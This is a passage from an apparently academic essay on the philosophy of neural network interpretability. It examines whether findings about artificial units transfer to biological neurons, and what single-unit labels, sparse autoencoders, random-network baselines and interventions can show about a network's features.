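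These networks imitated a simulation of a neuron, so the result depends on how faithful the simulation is. The number of layers also depends on the accuracy required and the design of the network, and it doesn't mean that the cell contains layers. But the result suggests that single units shouldn't be matched with single neurons. If it takes a whole network to do what one neuron does, a property of one unit might correspond to something that happens in part of a dendrite, and a property of one neuron to something a large group of units does together. Findings might still carry over between larger structures, such as a layer and a brain area.

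Piccinini argues in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* that neural computation is its own kind of computation. He says it is generally not digital, because it depends on the frequency or timing of spikes, which are not features of digital signals. He says it is not analog either, because neural signals consist mainly of spikes that are mostly all-or-none. If he is right, the fact that brains compute is not enough to show that results about digital computation apply to them. But he also tells a reader of his post that neural processes are importantly analogous to what computers do, which is why both count as computation. On his view, a finding that depends on the timing of spikes would not carry over to ordinary artificial networks, because their units don't spike, but a finding that depends only on how strongly a neuron responds still might.

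### Likeness of function

The case for transfer usually starts from what units and neurons do rather than what they are made of. In *Are Artificial Neurons Neurons?*, Brinz compares three types of artificial element and concludes that some are functional analogues of neurons, but this conclusion may not cover the units of an ordinary network. The paper discusses the three types in connection with neuromorphic engineering, which builds electronic circuits that physically imitate neurons, and these circuits are probably the clearest analogues.

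Units in an ordinary network might also share functions with neurons under the causal-role theory, which defines a part's function only by what it contributes to the larger system. If a unit helps InceptionV1 find boundaries and a neuron helps an animal find them, the two have similar functions at that level of description. The selected-effects theory is harder to apply because it requires a history of selection. Training adjusts a unit's weights to reduce the network's errors, which resembles selection in some ways, but it repeatedly modifies one network rather than selecting among competing organisms.

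In *Can Artificial Neurons Perform the Functions of Biological Neurons?*, Brinz (2025) takes a neuron's function to be its role in a neural mechanism. If neural mechanisms compute, that role is to change state as an appropriate computational description requires; otherwise it is electrochemical signalling. Brinz concludes that networks on digital hardware can perform neurons' functions if neural mechanisms compute and symbolic models describe them best. He concludes that neuromorphic circuits can perform some of those functions even if the brain does not compute, or if more biological models describe it better. Interpretability researchers mostly study networks on digital hardware, so the case for their units depends on both conditions for that hardware. Piccinini would accept that brains compute, but his claim that neural computation is generally not digital makes the condition about symbolic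 models doubtful.

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* draws a related distinction between a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with its target, and a duplicate, which also has the relevant measurable properties and works by the relevant causal processes. For example, a forest fire can be modelled simply as a grid in which each cell is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree, and burning trees ignite their neighbours. A laptop running this model simulates a fire, but nothing in it burns. Matches arranged on a chessboard so that each one lights the next duplicate a forest fire in the respects the model covers.

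By this standard, a network on an ordinary computer only simulates neural computation. The computer typically stores an activation as a pattern of charge in 32 capacitors. If the activation rises by half, the pattern changes to the code for the new number, but no charge or voltage rises by half. Under another coding convention, the original pattern could stand for a different number. The capacitors for two connected units also interact no more directly than those for two unconnected units. Analog chips can avoid these problems by storing each weight as an electrical resistance that changes in proportion to the weight.

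This doesn't rule out transfer from ordinary networks, because a simulation is enough for many findings. People can use the forest-fire model on a laptop to reason about how a fire will spread, though not about how hot it will get. What a high-low frequency detector responds to seems to depend on the mathematics of the network and the images it learned from. If so, it won't matter whether the network is built from capacitors or resistors. The energy a network uses depends on its hardware, so we would learn very little about a brain by measuring it on a digital chip.

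Two things can share a function but perform it differently. An artificial heart made of metal and ceramics pumps blood, and a surgeon can learn from it how much flow a patient needs, but not how heart muscle contracts. Similarly, knowing that a unit and a neuron both help to find boundaries does not show that they do it by the same steps.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins try to close this gap in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 1* (2024), where they argue that some networks describe the brain's mechanisms and do not merely imitate its results. They build on Kaplan and Craver's requirement, quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to the components, activities and organisation of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components.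 Cao and Yamins apply this requirement to an abstract description of the brain, which can leave out a great deal but must be detailed enough to produce the behaviour from the inputs.

They then propose to match networks to brains by the principles that neuroscientists use to match one animal's brain to another's. Neuroscientists generalise from one monkey to another even though no two monkeys' brains match neuron for neuron. Anyone who rejects every transfer of findings from a network to a brain because the network's units don't pair off with neurons would have to reject those generalisations too. This is probably the best answer to Green's demand that each unit correspond to something, because it replaces that demand with a standard that brains can meet.

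The weakness is that neuroscientists comparing two monkeys rely on more than the matching. They already know that both animals have the same kinds of cells, developed in the same way and share ancestors. The same degree of match between a monkey and a network has no such support. Colaço and colleagues add that researchers map units to firing rates by linear regression, which fits a weighted combination of activations to each neuron's rate, and that the result is hard to interpret. They say it is far from obvious how Cao and Yamins's abstract equivalence between the network's operations and the brain's activities works.

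A mapping with too few constraints can make almost any two systems match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that such mappings may allow too many claims about what a system represents. They propose causal abstraction, which compares a system with a simpler model of it by intervening on both. Changing a part of the system should have the effect that the model predicts for changing the corresponding variable. This test is much stricter than correlation, because two systems can go through similar states on the same images and still respond differently when someone changes a part.

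### Why a good match is not enough

Much of the evidence for likeness consists of correlations between networks and brains or behaviour. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, translate the usual reasoning from such evidence into formal logic. Let P be "the model correlates with human behaviour or brain data" and Q be "the model does what humans do". Guest and Martin find that researchers often appear to argue as follows:

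P → Q (if P, then Q)
P
Therefore Q

This form of argument, modus ponens, is valid, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The doubtful premise is P → Q. Guest and Martin think that nobody would explicitly accept it about something as complex as a brain, since systems that work quite differently can produce correlated results. Researchers' behaviour also shows that they do not accept it. If P → Q were true, a network that failed to do what humans do could not correlate with human data. But when a network mistakes an altered image of a panda for a gibbon, researchers conclude that the network needs changing or that the likeness ends there, not that its correlations with human data were mistaken.

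The defensible conditional runs the other way, since a model that really does what humans do should correlate with human data. The argument then becomes:

Q → P
P
Therefore Q

The step from these premises to Q is the invalid one, an error logicians call affirming the consequent. If it rained, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

Guest and Martin illustrate the point with two clocks that look identical from the front, one clockwork and the other digital. Both show the correct time, but nobody could learn about the clockwork one's gears by opening the digital one. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The matching argument from analogy fails for the same reason. It would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that digital clocks need winding because they show the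 time as clockwork clocks do.

The same faulty step can occur in comparisons between animals. In Guest and Martin's example, researchers find that activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects, correlates between monkeys and humans, and infer that both species draw the same behaviourally important distinctions. Yet inferences from monkeys to humans are often reasonable. Guest and Martin draw on the philosopher John Norton, who holds that facts about the subject, not logical form, justify an induction. One sample of a chemical element is enough to establish the melting point of the rest because all samples of an element are alike, but waxes are mixtures that vary, so one piece of wax is not enough. For monkeys and humans, the relevant facts include common descent and similar anatomy. Researchers have to find other facts to justify an inference between a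 network and a brain.

Affirming the consequent is a fallacy only when someone presents the conclusion as certain. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same form, and scientists can hardly do without it. How much a match supports a shared mechanism depends on how often models with other mechanisms would match too. Suppose that 20 out of 100 candidate models share the brain's mechanism for some task, and that 18 of those 20 match the brain data. If 48 of the other 80 also match, only 18 of the 66 matching models share the mechanism, or 27%. If only 4 of the other 80 match, 18 of the 22 do, or 82%. Passing a test that most trained networks would pass is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, however high the correlation. Guest and Martin doubt that neuroscience has good enough candidate explanations to choose among yet, which would make these proportions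 hard to estimate.

### Whether the parts of a network can stand for parts of a brain

Surrogative inference is philosophers' term for learning about one thing by reasoning about a model of it. In many models, the parts stand for features of what is being modeled. A linear model of crop yields, for example, might multiply rainfall by 0.3, and a farmer can read that number as the extra yield to expect from each extra unit of rain, other things being equal. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that generic deep networks usually lack parts that people can read in this way. The weights need not be connected to features of what is being modeled, and single units often respond to odd mixtures of features. Scientists apply the network's predictions to the world without reasoning about the network's parts.

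Kieval considers two kinds of theory about scientific representation. Under substantive theories, a model must have some real relation to its target, such as similarity, and users must interpret the model's parts to establish that relation. Generic networks don't meet this requirement because their users do not interpret the parts. Deflationary theories require only that a community have good practices for drawing conclusions from the model. Networks come closer to meeting this requirement, but if any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another is enough, the idea of representation means almost nothing.

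Kieval thinks that interpretability mostly does not provide the missing meanings, because methods such as silencing or replacing activity explain what the network does rather than what the target is like.

Kieval's solution is to use theory when designing the network. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, requires its estimated distances between amino acids to satisfy the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Real distances obey this rule, so the constraint gives scientists some reason to think that the network has learned something about real proteins, even if they cannot interpret its units. Kieval calls this indirect characterisation. He admits that it does not give each part a meaning, and that the reason it provides can be overturned.

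Kieval sets aside networks that serve as models of the brain as a special case, but the idea extends to them fairly naturally. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that convolutional networks grew out of the study of cells in the visual cortex, while transformers had no biological inspiration. By Kieval's reasoning, there would be a better case that a convolutional network such as InceptionV1 represents the visual cortex than that a language model represents the brain's language areas. But this case covers only what the designers borrowed, and researchers cannot discover a feature that they built in. If the designers made a network process images in stages because the cortex does, those stages are not fresh evidence about the cortex. High-low frequency detectors are more interesting in this respect because nobody designed them.

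### What a justified transfer requires

Anyone carrying a finding over has to say exactly what the finding is and at what level it holds. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a network's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, even though different components carried it out. A finding about the algorithm is therefore more likely to hold in a brain than one about particular units. If a property disappears when researchers retrain the same network from a different random start, there is little reason to expect it in an animal.

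Researchers also need to know what the property depends on in the system where they found it, and whether the other system has the same thing. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) notes that a mechanistic model can make predictions about any circumstances in which the same processes are presumed to operate. To carry a finding between a network and a brain, researchers need evidence that the same processes operate in both. For the high-low frequency detectors, they would need evidence that blur marks boundaries in what the animal sees, and that the animal's visual system could use it. They would also need a reason to think that the property does not depend on any of the known differences between the two systems, including spikes, dendrites and the way each system learns.

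Researchers who cite a match between the two systems as evidence should choose one that would be unlikely if the mechanisms differed. Similar responses to ordinary photographs may be weak evidence, since many different networks might produce them. Similar responses to unusual images, or similar changes after researchers silence corresponding parts, would usually be stronger evidence.

Hu and colleagues add that a network may solve its task with computations unlike those that produced its training data, so researchers need tests that are independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model. For a claim about neurons, that usually means recording from them. The analogy has to justify the conclusion by itself only when researchers cannot make those recordings, as is often the case for single neurons in healthy people. Mistakes about the similarity are also hardest to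 catch in those cases.

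## What recordings of single units show

A unit's activations do not by themselves show what it does, so researchers have to interpret them. They usually look at the inputs that excite the unit most, synthesise an input that excites it even more, or ask a language model to label it. Each method relies on assumptions that do not come from the recording.

### How researchers label a unit

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the unit most strongly. The result depends on the collection, since photographs without bicycles cannot reveal that a unit responds to bicycles. It also depends on how many photographs the researcher looks at. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 photographs, and 300 of them show dogs, including the 20 that activate it most strongly. A researcher who looks only at those 20 could label the unit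 "dog", but that label is wrong for 70% of the photographs that activate it. Whether the weaker activations matter depends on what later layers do with them, which a recording of this unit does not show.

Researchers can also synthesise an image that strongly activates a unit, without relying on a collection of existing images. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly calculate how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation and adjust the pixels to increase it. This often produces fine stripes and other small-scale patterns that mean nothing to people. According to an essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, researchers add constraints to suppress these patterns, and they keep the constraints that make the images easier to understand. This biases the finished image away from whatever would excite the unit most. Nobody has conclusively shown that networks ignore such patterns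 in ordinary photographs.

The essay compares this with a psychologist who tries one analysis after another until a result is significant. Exploring data in this way can suggest a hypothesis but cannot test it. Likewise, if researchers adjusted a method until it produced intelligible images, those images are poor evidence that the units themselves are intelligible. A tuning curve is better evidence in this respect, because when Olah and colleagues presented artificial curves at different angles to their curve detectors, the responses could have failed to follow the angle.

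Language models have too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers often ask another language model to do it. They show it passages that activate a unit, ask it to describe the unit, and test whether the description predicts which new passages will activate it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each description on 100 passages that activated the unit and 100 that did not.

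A description can fail this test, but one that passes may still be too broad. Suppose a unit responds to percent signs only in financial reports. If the researcher picks the inactive passages at random, few of them will contain a percent sign, so the label "percent signs" will score almost perfectly. The method also assumes that a short English description exists and that the labelling model will produce it.

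### Whether a single unit represents a concept

Even an accurate label may describe only what a unit responds to. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must coactivate with the concept, meaning that it becomes active when the input contains an instance of the concept. It must also have the concept's functional role, so that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's contribution to the model's predictions. A recording can test coactivation, but testing the functional role requires intervening on the part.

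Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use, but that the evidence for single units representing human concepts is very weak. In one of his examples, researchers synthesised three images for the same unit, changing the starting noise and the objective slightly each time. The images seem to show cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. A researcher who had made only one of them might have confidently labelled the unit.

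He also examines network dissection, in which Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the parts of an image where a unit was most active with the regions that people had marked as showing a concept. They scored the match by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. If each region covers 100 squares of a grid, a score of 0.3 means that they share about 46 squares, and a score of 0.04 means that they share about 8. They set the threshold for a match at 0.04, and their best examples reached only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network that did best on this measure, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold, and up to 37 of them matched the concept "airplane".

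These scores are low, but they measure how closely the area a unit responds to matches an object's outline, while Freiesleben's first condition, coactivation, only requires the unit to respond when the object is present. A unit that responds only to dogs' noses would overlap very little with the outline of a whole dog, yet it might be active whenever a dog faces the camera.

On functional role, Freiesleben cites a follow-up study in which removing units reduced accuracy on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This is doubtful, because a network may work without any one of several duplicate units but not without all of them. His stronger evidence comes from Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, which controlled how selective units became during training. Discouraging units from specialising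 in particular classes sometimes improved the network's performance, so a network does not seem to need single units that stand for classes.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that deep networks obviously have representations in the sense that neuroscientists and AI researchers usually intend, namely internal states that have identifiable effects on behaviour. Philosophers of science more often mean that a model's parts correspond to parts of the thing modelled, as in the linear model of crop yields. In some models of flowing liquids, by contrast, imaginary points move about a grid, and most of the details correspond to nothing in a real liquid even though the overall pattern of flow is right. Duede argues that deep networks are more like the models of liquids. People assign meanings to a network's inputs and outputs, but there is no good general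 reason to believe that the units between them stand for individual aspects of the world.

Some argue that each layer of a network composes simpler concepts into more complex ones. Duede describes a network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a material forms. Its makers reported that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers captured interactions between elements. Duede agrees that the layers compose mathematical functions, but replies that calling those functions concepts assumes what the makers needed to show.

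Another argument is that the network distributes its representations over many units. Duede says that if each unit stands for some simple property, the argument again assumes its conclusion. If instead every unit helps to represent everything, a single unit's contribution depends on accidents of training, so adding one training example or retraining the network would change it.

The objection about accidents may be too strong, because retraining could change every weight and still leave each unit responding to much the same things. Researchers can measure how much retraining changes units, and some units recur in separately trained networks. But Duede's conclusion fits Kieval's point that interpretability mostly explains what a network does, not what the phenomenon it models is like. For example, researchers could know how the materials network groups elements without yet knowing more about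 materials.

### When the units' own axes are special

Recording units one at a time also assumes that units are the right things to record. A layer with two units produces two numbers for each input, which can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis per unit. But the same points can be described using other axes.

Suppose two units give (3, 1) for input A and (1, 3) for input B. A researcher could instead use the sum of the two activations and the difference between them, dividing each by √2 to keep distances the same:

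| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum/√2 | Difference/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | −1.41 |

Each unit responds to both inputs, A and B, but prefers one of them. The sum of the two units' activations is the same for both inputs, so a researcher who recorded only the sum could not tell A from B. The difference between the activations is positive for A and negative for B, so it would look like a perfect detector. The sum and difference together contain the same information as the two activations, and the network is the same whichever pair is recorded.

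Whether the units' own axes are special depends on what the network does with the activations. If later layers only take weighted sums of them, nothing favours one pair of axes over the other. Weights of 2 and 1 on the units give 7 for A and 5 for B. Weights of about 2.12 and 0.71 on the new axes give 7 and 5 as well, so a network built around the new axes could do exactly the same thing. A transformer's residual stream is roughly like this, because layers read from it and add to it through weights. (In some models, a step that rescales the numbers is a partial exception.)

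A nonlinearity applied to each unit separately makes the units' own axes special. For example, a rectifier turns the weighted sums (3, −1) into (3, 0). On axes at 45 degrees to the units' own, the same sums are (1.41, 2.83). Both numbers are positive, so a rectifier applied there would change nothing, and converting back would give (3, −1). Applying the rectifier on different axes can therefore change what the network computes. Units in InceptionV1 and in a transformer's MLP layers resemble neurons in this respect, since a neuron's firing threshold also applies to one cell at a time.

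The order of a network's units is arbitrary, and so is the scale of activations in units with a rectifier. Paulo and Belrose note that reordering the units, along with their connections, makes no difference. Doubling a rectifier unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weights doubles every activation a researcher records from it, but leaves the network's output unchanged. It therefore means little to say that one such unit responds twice as strongly as another.

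A special axis also doesn't have to mean anything to people. Bau and colleagues tested whether units' axes match human concepts by rotating them, much as in the example, and found that the original axes matched better than the rotated ones. This is probably the best evidence in Freiesleben's review for studying single units. The rotated axes were arbitrary, though, and other axes might match even better than the units' own.

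### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many units respond to things that seem unrelated, as the one with cat heads and cars does. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Some of them may respond to a single property that people have not noticed, perhaps a texture that fur and bodywork share. But the most influential explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trace to Elhage and colleagues (2022). According to this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The layer's activity x is then

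x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here each f is a feature's direction and each a is how strongly that feature is present. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of units, but most of the a's are zero for any one input.

Three features can share two units if their directions are 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). One can estimate a feature's strength by multiplying each unit's activity by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding the products. When only the first feature is present, the estimates are 1 for the first and −0.5 for each of the others, and a rectifier sets the negative values to zero. When two features are present, the estimate for each is 0.5, which is too low, but one can still tell which two are present. When all three are present, they cancel out and the activity is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only if few features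 are present at once.

Someone who recorded only the first unit would measure 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features. The unit would look polysemantic because it helps represent all three. If networks work this way, labeling units is a mistake, and researchers should look for the directions instead.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on activity recorded from the first. Its own units are called latents, and it usually has many more of them than the recorded layer has units. It computes

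z = f(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The first line, the encoder, turns the activity x into a list of latent activations z. The second line, the decoder, uses them to reconstruct the activity as x̂. Each latent has a direction in the decoder, and researchers call this direction a feature. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

so the autoencoder pays for reconstruction errors and also for using its latents. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the price of using them. In TopK autoencoders, a common alternative, the researcher fixes how many latents can be active at once.

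The earlier example, with every direction given length 1, shows how the penalty affects the choice of axes. Describing A as (3, 1) on the units' axes gives a penalty of 3 + 1 = 4 before multiplying by λ, and so does describing B. On the sum and difference axes, the penalty for each is about 4.24. But an autoencoder could give one latent the direction of A and another the direction of B. Each input would then need only one active latent, and the penalty would be about 3.16, the lowest possible for an exact reconstruction. All three descriptions fit the recording perfectly, and training favors the third only because the autoencoder's designers assumed that good descriptions are sparse.

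### Whether features are observed or constructed

A latent's activation is as easy to read as any other unit's, but the latent is part of the autoencoder, not the network under study. Its direction lies in the network's activation space, but so do infinitely many others. Neuroscientists do something similar when they sort the signal from an electrode into spikes from separate cells. However, the cells exist whether or not the sorting is correct, and neuroscientists can check some of the results by recording directly from one of them. Researchers who extract features from a language model have no comparable way to check them.

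Researchers can at least check whether the method gives the same answer twice. Before training, a program sets an autoencoder's weights to random numbers, which depend on a number called the seed. If features existed independently of the method, autoencoders trained on the same recordings from different seeds should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two autoencoders one-to-one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with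 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the latents without a counterpart in the other autoencoder had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, although its closest match in the other autoencoder was almost entirely different. A convincing label is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses.

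Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and checked how often each of 16,384 features had a close match in the other runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the test required only the decoder directions to match and the autoencoders were smaller, which Paulo and Belrose found goes with higher agreement. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable with ten billion tokens.

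The unstable features were mostly about the surface of the text. Their descriptions mentioned fragments of words about three times as often as descriptions of stable features did. Removing them from the reconstruction also made relatively little difference to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often find the same region of activation space but choose different axes within it, just as one could describe two units by their activations or by the sum and difference of those activations. In artificial data where some features shared a plane, autoencoders recovered the plane but not the individual directions within it.

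This explanation may be right, but by the researchers' measure the unstable features in GPT-2 span about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and even two unrelated regions of that size would overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues have better evidence from a classifier, which they trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one autoencoder and which worked almost as well on another. They do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

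The features an autoencoder finds depend on the amount of training data as well as the seed. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet even the smallest amount gave reconstructions only modestly worse than the full amount, so a good reconstruction does not show that the features would stay the same with more data. When they chose varied activity instead of a random sample, the labels usually scored better but the reconstructions were worse.

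Even if different autoencoders found the same features, those features could be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activity in a space of 100 dimensions, made by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as features seem to do in language models. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in this activity, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

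In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, one of the three poor performers, BatchTopK, was almost exactly as stable as TopK, and another, JumpReLU, was more stable. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between seeds as a sign that autoencoders have found the right features.

A feature found by reconstructing recorded activity is partly observed and partly constructed. The activity limits which directions give a good reconstruction, and some directions turn up in nearly every run. But the researcher chooses how many features there are, how sparse they should be and what data to use, and these choices affect which features appear. Using features to steer models provides a different kind of evidence about the features.

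### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Likewise, if a researcher tested all 98,304 MLP units in GPT2-medium for a link with some label, and none had one, about 4,900 would still pass at the usual 5% level.

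Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has its own dead salmon, the randomly initialised network. Such a network has the usual units and connections, but its weights are random numbers and it has learned nothing. They cite studies in which five kinds of method produced plausible explanations of random networks:

- feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that seem to matter most to the output
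- probing, which trains a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's activity
- sparse autoencoders
- circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour
- causal abstraction, the method that Geiger and colleagues propose

In their own example, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Several patterns in its activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

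The probe's success is easier to explain than the salmon's. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so sentences with different words produce different activity, and a classifier can learn which patterns go with positive reviews. The probe correctly reads information about sentiment in that activity, but this does not show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

Automatic labels have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, the features received similar interpretability scores whether or not the model had been trained.

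Korznikov and colleagues instead used trained language models and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, the feature directions were random and never changed. In another, they had to stay close to their random starting points, though they could turn by up to 37°. In a third, the encoder's weights were random, which largely fixed what would activate each latent. The rest of each autoencoder could still learn. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well in a test of precise edits to the model. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

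Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares the network with randomised versions of itself. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B random ones, and scores how well each explanation fits. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real network reaches significance at the 5% level only if it scores higher than all 20.

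They tried this on 1,000 sentences from the film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech did better than a simple baseline on every layer, but only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent the tokens. Probes on the trained model's final layers still did significantly better, which suggests that those layers add something about location to what the embeddings contain.

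For a random comparison, researchers can use an untrained network, shuffle the labels, or rotate the activity onto random axes, depending on the claim. Rotation suits claims about single units because it shows whether the units' own axes do better than others. Bau and colleagues used it this way. An untrained network suits claims about what training has produced.

Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". They think the main problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the data equally well, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. They want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. Researchers should then report how uncertain the answer is. More data would not remove this uncertainty if the competing explanations predict the same results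 for everything the researcher measures.

These results also show when theory-dependence is a problem. The stains and microscopes that settled the dispute over neurons could have supported Golgi by revealing a continuous network. By contrast, a sparse autoencoder describes activity in terms of sparse features whether or not the network has learned any, so finding them is not by itself evidence for superposition. Theory-dependence is less of a problem when researchers add a test that the theory could fail. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2 and found that most features were unstable, although their labels could still score highly. Feature stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one much more clearly than label scores did.

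Theory often affects a finding through the choice of comparison rather than through the recording. One set of activations from a trained BERT supports the claim that sentiment can be read from its layers better than chance, but not the claim that sentiment is easier to read than it was before training. Testing whether brains and trained networks come to represent sentiment in the same way requires evidence for the second claim.

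## What changing a unit's activity shows

To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers change the unit's activity and look at what happens to the output. Neuroscientists do the same with neurons when they destroy tissue, pass current through an electrode or shine light on genetically altered cells. Some philosophers think such experiments also give us a special reason to believe that the thing manipulated exists, even if we can't see it or don't have the right theory of it.

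### Hacking's argument from manipulation

Ian Hacking defended this view, entity realism, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). His main example is an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons onto a very cold niobium ball to change its electric charge. Nobody can see an electron, but the physicists used electrons as a tool for investigating something else, and Hacking thinks this is reason enough to believe in them: "if you can spray them, they are real". He disagrees both with van Fraassen's agnosticism and with scientific realists, who believe in electrons because a successful theory requires them.

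Critics doubt that anyone can believe in electrons without believing a theory about them, because physicists who spray electrons have to know something about what electrons do, and that knowledge is already a piece of theory. Musgrave compares Hacking's position to believing in hobgoblins while having no beliefs about what hobgoblins are like. Drayson describes two ways of defending a weaker version of Hacking's position. Egg bases belief in an entity on the causal properties that instruments can detect, not on the properties that only a theoretical model assigns. Nanay holds that manipulation by itself supports only claims about particular cases, such as that these electrons changed this charge, and not general claims about electrons.

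In a 2022 paper, Nanay applies entity realism to mental representations. He cites experiments on motor representations, which guide movements such as reaching for a cup. When the experimenters changed an object's position or size, people's hands took a different path or opened to a different width. Nanay concludes that the experimenters manipulated the motor representation. Drayson replies that they manipulated the object and did nothing to the representation that resembles spraying. They inferred that the representation had changed because this would best explain the new movement, which is how a scientific realist argues.

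Thomson and Piccinini have better examples, because the experimenters intervened inside the brain. In the experiment already described, current applied to motion-selective neurons changed where monkeys moved their eyes. In another, researchers surgically damaged the part of the motor cortex that is active when monkeys move their arms. The monkeys became worse at reaching for and grasping food, in proportion to the volume of white matter removed. Drayson accepts that these experiments manipulate neural properties directly and that they might justify entity realism about those properties. But someone who denies that neurons represent anything can accept both results. Saying that the stimulated neurons represent leftward motion requires a theory of content. Treating two patterns of firing as the same representation also requires a general claim, which manipulation can't support on Nanay's own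 account.

This seems right about content, but manipulation can still test Thomson and Piccinini's criterion that the system uses the signal to guide behaviour. Manipulation therefore provides evidence about one part of a theory of representation, though it cannot replace the theory.

### Why being able to manipulate a unit is not enough

Units are much easier to manipulate than electrons or neurons. A researcher can use one line of code to set a unit's activation to any value without changing the rest of its layer. If being able to manipulate something is reason to believe it exists, we have excellent reason to believe that units exist.

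However, a researcher can also manipulate any other direction in a layer's activation space. In the earlier example with two units, input A gave activations of (3, 1) and input B gave (1, 3), and output weights of 2 and 1 turned these into outputs of 7 and 5. Silencing the first unit reduces the outputs to 1 and 3. The researcher can just as easily remove the difference between the units by setting both to their average. Both inputs then give activations of (2, 2) and an output of 6. No unit corresponds to the difference, yet removing it has a regular effect. Even a layer of two units has infinitely many directions that a researcher could manipulate this way.

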